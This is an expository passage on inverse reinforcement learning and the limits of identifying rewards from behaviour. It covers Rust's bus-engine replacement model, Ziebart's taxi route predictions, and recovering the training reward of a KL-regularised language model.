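Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust's simplest reward has two weights, one on replacing an engine and one on mileage, which stands for maintenance, fuel and passengers' ill will when a bus breaks down. If λ and γ are known, behaviour determines both weights. Replacement resets the mileage, so it has the same consequences whatever the mileage was. If a combination of the two features were a shaping term, v would therefore be the same at every mileage, and the combination would be constant. That constant would be zero, because keeping a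 new engine earns zero.

The trouble lies in γ. For one group of 37 buses, Rust estimated the weights with γ = 0.9999 per month and again with γ = 0, which describes a manager who never looks ahead. In units of λ, the results were:

| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Monthly cost per 5,000 miles on the engine | 0.0023 | 0.072 |
| Months of running at 200,000 miles that cost as much as a replacement | 110 | 2.7 |

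A manager who plans ahead replaces an engine to avoid slightly higher costs over many future months. If he considers only the current month, that month's costs must be much higher to explain the same decision. The monthly cost of wear therefore differs by a factor of 31 between a model that assumes planning and one that doesn't. Yet the two models fit almost equally well, and a test between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). On three other groups of buses, the planning model fit significantly better in the same test (p = 0.03). The value of the mileage weight rests mostly on the assumption that the manager plans ahead, which is plausible, and only a little on his decisions. Bills for fuel and repairs could have provided a check, but Rust did not have them.

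Rust used the estimates to predict how many engines the company would replace at other prices. Rawat and Rust compare such predictions to crash testing a policy in a computer before trying it on people.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to over 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested it on held-out trips. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75 per cent for a maximum-margin method and 72 per cent for the fastest route. The weights clearly contain some information about how taxi drivers choose routes, but predicting the fastest route was enough to get most of the score.

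This test does not check individual weights, some of which are ambiguous because the features are linearly dependent, as minutes and hours are. Suppose every mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under number of lanes. Raising the weight on every road type by 1 and lowering the weight on every speed by 1 then leaves each route's total unchanged. The data can therefore show how much worse a mile of local road is than a mile of motorway with the same speed and number of lanes, but not how much a driver dislikes a mile of local road in itself.

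Only the language-model study, of the three, has a known objective to compare against, because a model's developers know what they trained it to do. *Insights from the Inverse* reports that the recovered rewards approximated the original objectives and often did as well or better at reducing toxicity. The toxicity result is harder to interpret as a check on recovery, because a reward that produces better results than the original is probably not the same reward.

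Some of the ambiguity follows from how this kind of training usually works. The model maximises a reward minus λ times its divergence from the model it started as, so it resembles a soft-optimal expert whose entropy bonus is measured relative to that starting model. If training reaches the optimum, the formula for compatible rewards becomes

r(text so far, next word) = λ log(π/π₀) + v(text so far) − v(text with the next word),

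where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the next word. Summed over a whole response, the v terms leave one unknown number per prompt. An auditor with both models and a known λ could therefore work out how much better the training reward rated one response than another to the same prompt. But a reward that penalises an insult as soon as it appears and one that waits until the end of the response would produce exactly the same model.
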